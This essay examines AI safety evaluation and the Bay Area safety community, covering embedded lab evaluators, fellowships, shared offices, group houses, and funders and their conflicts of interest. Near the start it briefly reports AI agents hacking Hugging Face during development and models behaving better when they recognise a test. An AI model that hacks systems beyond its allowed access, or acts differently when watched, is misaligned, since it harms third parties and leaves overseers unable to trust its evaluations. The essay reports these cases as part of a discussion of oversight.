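Supporters of embedding reply that evaluators without inside access may be independent but have too little to evaluate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only a finished model shortly before release. A lab may use a model internally long before then, and some of the worst risks could arise at that stage. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, which outsiders can't observe by prompting the model. A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use.

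Apollo Research gives the recent example of OpenAI's AI agents hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened long before development reached the final version, so tests of that version could not have caught it.

Stronger evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which had a public and a private version. In the public version, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of the public version alone could not have known how close the judgement was.

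For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR needed a confidential document, which Anthropic could have sent to an evaluator anywhere. The fifteen interviews and the internal data may have added a lot, but readers can't tell how much. The assessment disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR had examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

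Redactions make evaluators' independence more important, because readers who can't check the evidence have to trust the evaluators' judgement. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, which most labs don't share, according to EconoTimes.

A hypothetical example shows how access and independence trade off. Suppose a lab has a serious hidden problem. An outsider without access would have a 10% chance of finding it and would always report it. An embedded evaluator would have an 80% chance of finding it but, because of ties to the lab, would report only half of what it found. The embedded evaluator would still expose the problem 40% of the time, four times as often as the outsider. It would do worse than the outsider only if it reported fewer than one in eight of the problems it found.

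People may read too much into a clean report. If the public believes that the embedded evaluator reports every problem it finds, a clean report should lower the public's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to about 5%. If the evaluator reports only half of the problems it finds, the true chance is about 13%. A lab could then use the report to justify risks that the public would otherwise have questioned.

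Access is therefore worth having even if the evaluator is somewhat biased, provided that the public knows about the bias. But access does not require evaluators to befriend lab staff or live in Berkeley. Governments could pay evaluators and give them a legal right to enter labs, so that a lab could no longer punish criticism by withdrawing permission. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments might support embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be, and the European Union's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject. Evaluators with a legal right of entry could live in Brussels or Washington and travel to San Francisco when needed.

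## Shared offices, group houses and social networks

Only a few evaluators have desks inside the labs. Other safety researchers in the Bay Area meet lab staff, funders and one another at shared offices, talks, parties and group houses. Most evidence about this network is testimony from people who run it, benefited from it or became unhappy with it.

### From a first visit to a job

Parts of the network are open to anyone. In the autumn of 2026, a couple of dozen people from startups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and protest groups met for a Sunday afternoon picnic in a San Francisco park to discuss whether to slow AI down. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the organiser, Dony Christie, chose the park because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. *Location Discussion Takeaways* estimates that open meetups and parties in the Bay Area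 usually drew about 150 people before the pandemic.

Visitors who want a research job usually need more than a good conversation at a social event, because employers find it hard to judge someone with no record in the field. Training programmes help by giving newcomers a few months of work with an experienced researcher, who can then vouch for them.

MATS runs ten-week fellowships, pays fellows a stipend and covers their travel, meals and housing. It lets exceptional fellows take part remotely but prefers them to come to Berkeley or London. The summer 2022 cohort had 31 fellows. For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied and MATS made about 120 offers. According to MATS, more than 80% of fellows get another 6 to 12 months of funding, so a newcomer may do over a year of paid research before needing an employer.

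Constellation, the shared office in Berkeley, runs its own five-month, in-person fellowship. Its *Astra Fellowship* page describes weekly meetings with a mentor, shared daily meals and weekly seminars. As a fellow, Aryan Bhatt worked with Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He then joined Redwood, where he now runs a team, and he also mentors Astra fellows. Michael Chen worked with METR during his fellowship and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean first worked with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra. The scenario they started there became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of rapid AI progress, and they went on to co-found the AI Futures Project.

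Over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. MATS reports 75% for everyone who finished before 2026, counting jobs in alignment, transparency and security. Because both programmes select their fellows, a fairer test of their effect would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. MATS scores and ranks its applicants, so it already has much of the data it would need.

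When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents said better research or technical skills had made the difference, 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Connections and references were together named 45 times, compared with 32 for skills. People whose careers went well were probably more likely to reply, and the survey doesn't separate Berkeley fellows from London fellows. Still, it suggests that much of the benefit comes from the people fellows meet and the recommendations they get.

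### Constellation

Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research and is now an independent nonprofit. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy gave it $3 million for its office. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space* notes that people from roughly 20 organisations used the space at the time, including some of the funder's staff. The same page lists three other grants to Constellation, worth almost $20 million in total.

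The number of people using the office each week has grown. Constellation's job advertisement for a *Head of Communications* put it at over 100. A later advertisement, for a *Program Coordinator (analysis-focused)*, put it at over 250, from dozens of organisations, and the Astra page now gives more than 300. Berkeley's organisations have only about 131 technical safety staff, so more than half of the visitors must be other people, such as governance researchers, trainees, lab employees and guests from out of town.

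Visitors to Constellation can eat lunch and dinner there, attend talks, and stay until late in the evening. One of its workshops had speakers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, xAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Constellation's staff help run Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowship programmes and arrange visits for senior decision-makers who want to learn about AI risk. A newcomer may meet a future employer or funder at Constellation without trying to. Of the 34 people listed as Astra mentors in strategy and governance, 13 work for Coefficient Giving.

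According to Constellation's *Network & Research*, some papers exist only because their authors met in the office. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, says on the same page that conversations at Constellation were essential to forming his views on which research matters most. Constellation chose these examples for its own website, which is unlikely to feature researchers who found their time there unhelpful.

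Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, had a similar shared office nearby in Berkeley from August 2021 to March 2023. More than 100 people had regular access, but Ben Pace, who helped run it, thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. Lightcone (2023) included his view in the messages it published when it closed the office.

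Both accounts could be accurate. In the Harvard experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, meeting for an evening led to only about one extra joint grant application for every 830 pairs of researchers. But the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. At the experiment's rate, an office of 100 people, with 4,950 pairs, would produce about six extra collaborations, and an office of 300, with 44,850 pairs, would produce about 54. The comparison is loose, because the experiment studied medical researchers at a one-off event and nobody in an office of 300 meets everyone else. Still, a small office could produce very few new partnerships while a larger one has several successes to advertise.

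### Mox and the gap in San Francisco

San Francisco had the AI labs, but it had no large shared office for safety researchers until Mox opened in February 2025. One regular summer visitor recalled that between 2022 and 2024 the city's safety scene felt disconnected compared with Berkeley's. Mox's founders wanted to bring safety researchers and effective altruists together with the city's technology companies and labs. Mox named Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR.AI's shared office, FAR Labs, as its models.

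By early 2026 Mox had four floors, 183 members and 15 private offices. On a typical day 50 to 80 people worked there, and it had hosted 377 events in its first year. At one event, Anthropic research scholars presented a paper on misaligned AI that they had not yet published. Staff of 19 partner organisations, including Redwood Research and FAR.AI, can drop in for free, which gives Berkeley researchers somewhere to work between meetings in the city.

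Mox's founders had hoped that lab employees would use the building on evenings and weekends, but staff admitted in their planning notes that they were not doing a great job of this. The building is in a run-down area and isn't within walking distance of many labs. It has few safety organisations as tenants, partly because such organisations are still in Berkeley. Early in 2026 Mox was spending about $130,000 a month and earning about $100,000. Austin Chen, one of the founders, wrote in the comments on Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF* that the team spent much of its time looking for ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to technology startups.

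Chen would like Constellation to move to San Francisco, where he expects it would become the main meeting place for safety researchers. Based on his conversations with people at Constellation, he thinks a move is unlikely soon, if ever.

Mox also has to decide what a safety hub near the labs is for. In its notes, it considers hosting social events that connect lab staff with safety researchers, but also building an independent counterweight to the labs, possibly by organising protests. These aims would be hard to combine, because lab employees may not want to socialise in a building where other people are planning protests outside their offices.

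### Group houses

A group house is a shared home whose residents belong to the same community or profession. Many in the Bay Area are unconnected to AI. Some of these take their house rules from Burning Man, according to Asterisk's *Better Living Through Group Chemistry*. Of the 38 or so rationalist houses that mingyuan counted before the pandemic, about 30 were in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco.

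High rents are the simplest reason to share a house, but residents also wanted neighbours they liked. Four of the Berkeley houses ended up close together on Ward Street, and people there tried to turn the area into a centre for the community. They got first refusal on four more houses next door and advertised them to friends and readers. One had five bedrooms and cost about $5,500 a month, or $1,100 a room.

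Newcomers can look at online housing boards, but *Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) recommends asking people who already live in the area, because many rooms pass between acquaintances. This favours people who have friends there, though newcomers with few contacts can still find a place. One person who had recently moved from New York, for example, set up a house with three other Mox members after a post in an online chat group.

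Housemates learn things about each other that an interview wouldn't reveal, such as whether someone finishes what they start or admits mistakes, so they can give useful references. They also hear about jobs and half-formed ideas over dinner, and can ask each other for help without arranging a meeting.

Joel Becker, a researcher at METR, disclosed his ties, so his case is unusually well documented. He lives with Chen and with Rachel Shu, the director of Mox. He spoke about his research at an event at Mox and helped host a METR hackathon there, which drew 300 people. He estimated a roughly 50% chance that the hackathon would not have happened without Mox, but added that it turned out not to be very helpful. When Mox was raising money, he wrote publicly in its favour but held back a planned donation of $20,000 to $40,000, because a conflict of interest might limit his future work with Mox or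 its sister organisation.

In 2020 mingyuan listed several benefits of having so many people in one place. Both mingyuan and Oliver Habryka, who now runs Lightcone Infrastructure, had worked for four organisations in the rationalist and effective altruist communities without having to move, because so many were nearby. The list also includes finding close friends and partners, on the grounds that people work better when they are happy and settled.

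The main example of a chance meeting's influence is the relaunch of LessWrong, which had become much less active. Habryka thought he would probably not have taken it on if he hadn't known Vaniver, another long-time user, socially. Both had moved to the Bay Area to be near MIRI and CFAR. Vaniver gives the Bay Area less credit. He had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, and flew to gatherings to see people in person. As he remembers it, Habryka's decision firmed up around a New Year's party, a few months after Vaniver moved. Living nearby made their later meetings easier, but Vaniver's regular visits had already helped a good deal.

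### Loneliness and unwritten knowledge

People can be lonely even when they live among hundreds of others who share their interests. A recurring theme at one winter solstice gathering before the pandemic was that newcomers expected a community but found a crowd competing for the time of a few well-connected people. One enthusiastic visitor to Berkeley later guessed that about as many people dislike their first summer there as love it. The visitor had come to think that the benefits depended heavily on being outgoing and having access to a good office.

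More newcomers make this shortage worse. If ten well-known researchers each set aside two hours a week for half-hour conversations with people they don't know, they can see 40 people a week. If 300 newcomers want to talk to them, each newcomer gets one conversation about every seven or eight weeks, and doubling the number of newcomers doubles the wait. Newcomers could spend more time with one another, but they may see little point if they came to meet someone famous.

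Researchers elsewhere lose out when ideas circulate only in conversation. Around the time the Ward Street houses were filling up, one member of the community felt that what people discussed in person was far ahead of anything on their blogs. This weakens the argument that a researcher in Prague can keep up by reading the same posts as one in Berkeley. Leaving ideas unwritten also harms the people discussing them, because nobody outside the conversation can point out their mistakes. Nobody has measured how much goes unwritten or how long ideas usually take to be written up, and safety researchers do publish more freely than most companies.

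### Who gets in

Shared offices have to turn some people away, because an office that admits everyone fills up with people who don't work on AI safety, and researchers stop finding it useful. Choosing members well takes judgement. At Constellation, paid staff do this work and consider how an applicant's plans might reduce the risks from AI.

When deciding whom to invite to its office, Lightcone favoured people whose work its team respected, and people and organisations in good standing with the wider community, such as those with a major funder or many readers. It excluded anyone who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault, and anyone likely to put off many other users. Pace wrote that in the last year he had chosen mainly on good standing, although he did not think many of the people admitted this way had done great work.

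Selecting people by reputation can become circular. A researcher with a well-known funder gets a desk, meets more influential people and becomes better known, while an equally good researcher without such a funder stays outside. Habryka said he had given in to strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, which he later thought was probably a terrible mistake. He also worried that the offices had made inner circles more important, and he was sometimes afraid of being left out himself. Since he had founded the offices, newcomers probably felt this fear more strongly.

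One of Pace's interviewees often couldn't tell whether a newcomer was curious about a piece of research or was trying to work out what the community rewarded, because both kinds of newcomer asked similar questions. Mox has a milder version of this problem. In its planning notes, Mox asks how far to pursue prestigious researchers and organisations, how far to build a warm, open community, and whether it can do both.

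### When home, work and romance overlap

The friendships and relationships that mingyuan counted as a benefit can also make it harder to escape mistreatment. Someone whose housemate is a colleague, or a friend of their boss, may risk losing their home, their job and most of their friends if they complain.

In February 2023 Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that several women described sexual harassment or assault by men in effective altruism. The following month Ellen Huet reported similar accounts in Bloomberg Businessweek, mostly from the Bay Area's rationalist and AI safety circles. Some of the women thought the overlap between work and private life had made misconduct easier to excuse. One woman told TIME that an influential man arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview, that she was expected to stay at his home, and that he made a sexual remark to her there. The man later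 apologised publicly and resigned from the board of a leading effective altruism charity.

Some members of these communities replied that local organisations had already banned several of the men concerned, and that neither article showed that misconduct was more common there than elsewhere. The second point is fair, since no one has collected comparable figures, but it doesn't address the complaint that misconduct is harder to report when the same few people provide housing, jobs and friends. The British case shows that this can also happen outside the Bay Area. An organisation can reduce the risk by paying for hotel rooms, keeping hiring decisions away from friends and partners, and giving people an independent person to complain to.

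### Why Lightcone closed its office

Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used Lightcone's office at some point. It cost about $110,000 a month in rent, food and contractors, or up to about $1,100 for each person with regular access. Rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started in a flexible rented space and kept putting off a long lease. FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. FAR.AI now has its own shared office in Berkeley.

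In January 2023 Lightcone told users that it would close the office by the end of March. It had planned to move them to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel, but Habryka decided to make a clean break. He had justified the office with an argument that went roughly as follows:

1. A shared office helps the people in it do more of whatever they are already doing.
2. The AI safety and effective altruism communities are broadly on track to solve important problems.
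3. So an office for them does a lot of good.

Habryka had come to worry that helping people concerned about AI risk find each other and work faster might do harm. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major donor to effective altruism, had collapsed in November 2022 amid evidence of fraud, and Habryka did not think its dishonesty was far out of line with the community around it. He also believed that people worried about AI risk had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought powerful AI closer.

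This objection is more serious than the claim that the office didn't work, because it applies most strongly if the office worked well. The objection depends on what would have happened otherwise. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might have had similar rivals even if nobody had worried about AI risk, and those rivals might have had smaller safety teams. Habryka said he was quite uncertain about this. He also suspected that part of his gloom came from seeing a community he loved become more professional.

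Pace shared some of these doubts and had more practical ones too. Running two sites would have taken the team away from its other work, and he thought he would have to spend at least a fifth of each week in an office to understand how well it was working. He was also disappointed that users hadn't invested more in one another. But after interviewing 16 of them about the closure, he felt more hopeful about building something similar in future, because they described benefits he hadn't known of.

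### Lighthaven

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a venue that mostly hosts conferences and short programmes. In its announcement, *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*, Lightcone said it hoped the number of people working there would grow until the venue became the centre of a bustling community. The team has since become more cautious. In early 2025, Lighthaven had only 10 to 20 permanent residents, including Lightcone's own staff, and the team expected to add others very slowly.

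When a reader asked how Lighthaven differed from the office that Lightcone had regretted, the team's main answer was that it now charged for most things. People who use a free desk have a reason to please whoever provides it, while a customer who has paid for a conference can disagree with the owner and still come back next year. Charging excludes people who can't pay, and Lightcone accepts that some worthwhile events won't happen as a result.

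The team also considers Lighthaven less insular, because its large events bring in people from neighbouring communities. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025) reports more than 35 programmes and large events in a year, with many thousands of attendees. Fees don't cover all of the venue's costs, and about $500,000 of the organisation's funding went towards it that year. Lightcone warned that it would probably have to sell Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. Its fundraising page shows about $1.46 million.

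## Being near the funders

Like Lightcone, most safety nonprofits depend on donors, and one funder in San Francisco supplies most of the money. A researcher who lives nearby can get to know its grantmakers, the staff who investigate projects and recommend which ones to fund. These relationships may help good projects get money, but they may also give the grantmakers' friends an advantage.

### Who pays for AI safety research

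Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* notes that their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff of its own, so it relies on Coefficient Giving's.

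The table compares the main funders. Some of the figures are rough estimates from public statements, and these include some money twice because funders sometimes give through one another.

| Funder | Base | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | San Francisco | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Staff find most grantees themselves |
| Longview Philanthropy | London | $60 million | $350 million | Staff advise large donors |
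| OpenAI Foundation | San Francisco | None | $250 million | Gives from its stake in OpenAI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No central office | $35 million | $20–40 million | Several people assess applications for Jaan Tallinn |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Switzerland | $30 million | $100 million | Makes grants and invests for profit |
| Schmidt Sciences | New York | $10 million | $20 million | Funds mainly academics |
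| Manifund | Bay Area | $6 million | $6 million | Individuals each give away a budget, in public |
| Long-Term Future Fund | No central office | $3 million | Unknown | Makes small grants to individuals and new projects |
| Lightcone Commons | Berkeley | None | $20 million | Runs four application rounds a year |

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and 56% of the expected 2026 total. Funders based in the Bay Area account for about 72% of the 2026 total. Not all of their grantmakers live there. Coefficient Giving's head of AI policy works in Washington, for example, but Coefficient Giving has advertised roles in its chief executive's office with a preference for San Francisco. In 2023 some of its staff worked at Constellation, alongside people from organisations it funded.

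Coefficient Giving has about 70 people working on AI safety, so each would have to give away roughly $14 million in 2026. It regards staff time as the main limit on how much good it can do. Grantmakers with so little time have a strong reason to start with people they already know, and they may not consider a researcher they have never heard of.

Researchers can still get large grants without living in the Bay Area. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, to start an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after their first conversation. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at Britain's AI Security Institute in London. Both men were already well known, so their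 grants are weak evidence of how an unknown researcher in Toronto or London would fare.

### Better information or favour

A grantmaker who knows an applicant may judge the applicant's work more accurately, or may just want the applicant to succeed. More accurate judgement helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, whereas favouritism helps both. The table gives invented funding rates for applicants a grantmaker knows.

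| Effect of knowing the applicant | Strong applicants funded | Weak applicants funded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% |
| Better information only | 40% | 10% |
| Favour only | 35% | 25% |
| Both | 45% | 15% |

If half the applicants are strong, a grantmaker who gains nothing from knowing them gives 60% of the grants to strong applicants. With both effects, the figure is 75%, so the grants are better on average despite the favour. But the grantmaker also funds 30% of acquaintances instead of 25%, which leaves less money for strangers.

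In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li measured both effects at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research. An earlier draft, Li (2013), describes the method in detail and uses data from almost 100,000 grant applications.

Committees of working scientists score these applications. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so she had to separate the effect of closeness from that of quality. Each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary ones, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among those reviewers. Such applicants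 should be about equally good, so differences in their success should come from having more influential reviewers close to them.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. The NIH expects so much preliminary work that scientists often publish the research even if they don't get the grant. She matched applications to papers on the same subject that came out too soon for a grant to have affected them, and used the papers' citations to measure the quality of the applications.

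Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in the application's quality. But committees also judged these applicants more accurately. The link between scores and quality was more than 50% stronger when at least one permanent member worked in the applicant's area. Li estimated that treating close applicants as strangers would lower the quality of the funded research by 2% to 3%. The published article concludes more cautiously that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

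Li thought that favour could do harm. She told the American Economic Association (2017) that a student from a minority or a rural institution might never enter a field that looked like an "old boys club". In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), she said that researchers who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their work. Her estimate of 2% to 3% leaves out people who never apply.

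Other evidence on whether reviewers favour people and work close to them is mixed. Reviewers of neuroscience papers at the journal *PLOS ONE* gave slightly higher scores to authors closer to them in the co-authorship network. But when a leading research university randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, the evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise.

Li's result supports letting AI safety experts judge work in their own area, but it gives much less support to letting them judge their friends' work, because a reviewer can cite someone they have never met. NIH committees also have dozens of members, while a typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A single colleague is less likely than a full committee to notice favouritism, particularly if the colleague has the same friends.

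### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The best-documented case of close ties between a funder and a grantee in AI safety is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave OpenAI in 2017. OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which it would pay $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with another board member.

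Open Philanthropy (2017) expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI and DeepMind best combined leading AI research, top researchers and an explicit aim of building transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world on a very large scale. If such AI arrived within 20 years, Open Philanthropy expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risks.

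Open Philanthropy also counted location in the grant's favour. Both organisations were in San Francisco, and some of their staff already knew each other, which it thought would make communication more productive.

Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced its grant to OpenAI. It had also relied heavily on its technical advisers' views when it judged OpenAI one of the two most suitable organisations, though it did not say which advisers.

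Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was unusually large. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years that October, one-eighth as much. Open Philanthropy defended the size partly by arguing that OpenAI had other large sources of income, so the grant would not make it too dependent on one funder.

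Karnofsky's ties to OpenAI probably gave him better information about it, since he could learn at home how seriously its researchers took safety. Another funder would have struggled to find this out. The ties also gave him personal reasons to want OpenAI to do well. A funder without them might still have made the grant, since few organisations were doing advanced AI research and openly worrying about its risks. A single grant is not enough evidence to separate the influence of better information from that of favouritism.

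The partnership did not give Open Philanthropy lasting influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, according to Fortune (2025). That year the Amodeis and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders did so mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, later joined Anthropic.

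### What disclosure can and can't do

Disclosure gives outsiders a reason to look more closely at a decision. Without it, nobody outside the two organisations could have known that the head of the funder lived with two of the grantee's researchers. But disclosure doesn't make the decision less biased. A reader who knows about Karnofsky's engagement still can't tell whether an impartial funder would have given OpenAI $30 million, $10 million or nothing. Disclosure also doesn't help an applicant who lost out because they had no friends at the funder.

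Disclosure also reduces the privacy of staff and grantees. In August 2017, five months after the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, some had intruded unnecessarily on people's private lives. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that readers needed to understand a grant. Grantmakers still had to tell the colleagues who approved their grants about relevant relationships. Open Philanthropy did not want to rule out grants to people its staff knew, because it thought it would then miss some of its best opportunities.

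Internal disclosure can work well if the person approving the grant is independent and has time to check it, but outsiders can't judge whether that happens. Some other funders publish more. GiveWell's *Relationship Disclosures*, for instance, explains that Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board but takes no part in its decisions about two charities whose heads help choose some of Anthropic's directors. Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation now closed, more strictly required anyone with a conflict of interest to withdraw from the decision, and it published the conflict if it approved the grant.

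### Do Bay Area applicants get more than their share?

Nobody has published data that could show whether funders favour Bay Area organisations. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants online, so someone could add up the money by city, but the totals would be hard to interpret. Suppose Bay Area organisations received 60% of the money while employing 43% of the technical researchers. The difference could come from favouritism, higher salaries, larger computing bills or better projects.

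Success rates would be more informative, but they would require data on rejected applicants, which funders rarely publish. Even if 30% of Bay Area applicants got grants, compared with 20% of others, the Bay Area applicants might simply be stronger. A proper test would need at least the following for every application:

- where the applicant lived, and how well they knew the grantmaker
- a score from a reviewer who had no ties to the applicant
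- the decision and the size of any grant
- what the applicant went on to do, with or without the money

An economist could use these records to look for the two patterns that Li found. If grantmakers favoured people they knew, they would fund acquaintances more often than equally strong strangers. If they had better information about people they knew, they would be better at telling strong applicants from weak ones among acquaintances than among strangers. Applicants in London who know the grantmakers well would help separate the effect of friendship from that of location.

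The field may be too small for application data to reveal a mild preference for Bay Area applicants. With 500 applicants from the Bay Area, 500 from elsewhere and an overall success rate of about 20%, a gap of up to five percentage points between the two groups' success rates could arise by chance. Application records would also miss part of any such preference at Coefficient Giving, which finds most of its grantees itself, so it would need to record whom its staff considered as well as who applied.

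### Rules and remedies

Coefficient Giving's rules are now more detailed than the ones it published in 2017. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grantmakers to keep a list of relevant relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. Coefficient Giving's lawyers then recommend how to handle each conflict, such as by having the grantmaker tell the people who approve the grant, asking for an independent reviewer, or removing the grantmaker from the investigation. The policy generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, as Karnofsky joined OpenAI's.

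The Long-Term Future Fund's rules have required recusal (withdrawing from a decision because of a conflict of interest) when a grantmaker is in a romantic relationship with an applicant or was in one during the previous year. The fund chose to require it for few other conflicts. In a small field, strict recusal can remove the only person who understands a project. The others may then have to rely on that person's judgment of its quality, so the conflict can still affect the decision, or turn down a good project. Hiring an outside expert to review the project would solve this but take some time and money.

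Open calls for applications let people apply even if no grantmaker knows them, but don't guarantee that reviewers will judge their applications fairly. Removing names from proposals would help only a little, because in a field of about 1,100 people a reviewer can often guess who wrote a proposal.

Several independent grantmakers give applicants more than one chance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several people to assess the same applications, and Lightcone Commons uses the same process. At Manifund, each grantmaker can decide alone, so one person who dislikes a project can't block it. The alternatives to Coefficient Giving are small, though. Manifund made 234 grants with its $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000, which might pay one researcher for a few months. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which nobody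 at Manifund could replace.

Grantmakers are less independent than they appear if they live in the same city and ask the same people for advice. An applicant who is unpopular in Berkeley might get a bad reference from all of those advisers. Hiring grantmakers in London, Toronto or Singapore would widen the search more than hiring the same number in San Francisco, although those grantmakers would know less about Bay Area applicants.

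### Money from Anthropic shares

Funders now have financial as well as personal ties to the labs. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic when it raised $124 million in 2021, and Moskovitz attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the New York Times reported that the couple's stake would be worth billions of dollars (quoted at length in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). The couple moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit, so it isn't known whether Good Ventures owns the shares.

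Anthropic's staff may soon give away much more. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with more shares. Many of its 5,300 employees can't sell or donate most of their stock until spring 2027.

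AI safety will compete with causes such as global health and animal welfare for this money, but even a small share would change the field. If the founders spent 1% of the pledged $112 billion on AI safety each year, that would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. New donors with full-time jobs and no grantmaking staff will probably ask people they know for advice. Since Anthropic is in San Francisco, living nearby could become even more useful for safety researchers.

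Critics argue that organisations funded in this way can't judge the labs independently. The technology news site TNW wrote that "independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If Anthropic's share price falls, the people who examine its models may lose part of their funding. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by 28 November, according to Nolan. At $1 trillion, the founders' pledge would be worth about $75 billion, a third less than at the offering price.

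Even if such donors never threaten an evaluator or discuss the work, the evaluator might soften a criticism of Anthropic, judge OpenAI more harshly, or prefer laws that suit Anthropic. The concern also applies to work on Anthropic's rivals. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a Redwood researcher helped investigate. Redwood's largest known funder gets most of its money from a couple who had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. There is no evidence that this affected the investigation, but readers have reason to want to know about it.

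Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, denies that his organisation represents Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He also argued that companies shouldn't regulate themselves, that governments move too slowly, and that organisations such as Redwood would not exist without philanthropy.

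Berger's argument explains why donors should pay for this work, but it doesn't justify their owning shares in the companies being scrutinized. A better answer to concerns about those shares is that most of the $7 billion Coefficient Giving has given away came from Moskovitz and Tuna's Facebook fortune, as Smith notes in introducing the interview. That answer will weaken if Anthropic's staff become major donors.

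Moskovitz's own statement to the New York Times about the share offering also counts against the charge. He said that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". On the day of the offering, more than 100 people, including a former Anthropic researcher, protested outside the company's headquarters. The prospect of donations has not silenced everyone. But people who kept quiet to protect their funding would not appear in a news article, and an organisation with salaries to pay has more to lose by speaking out than a protester does.

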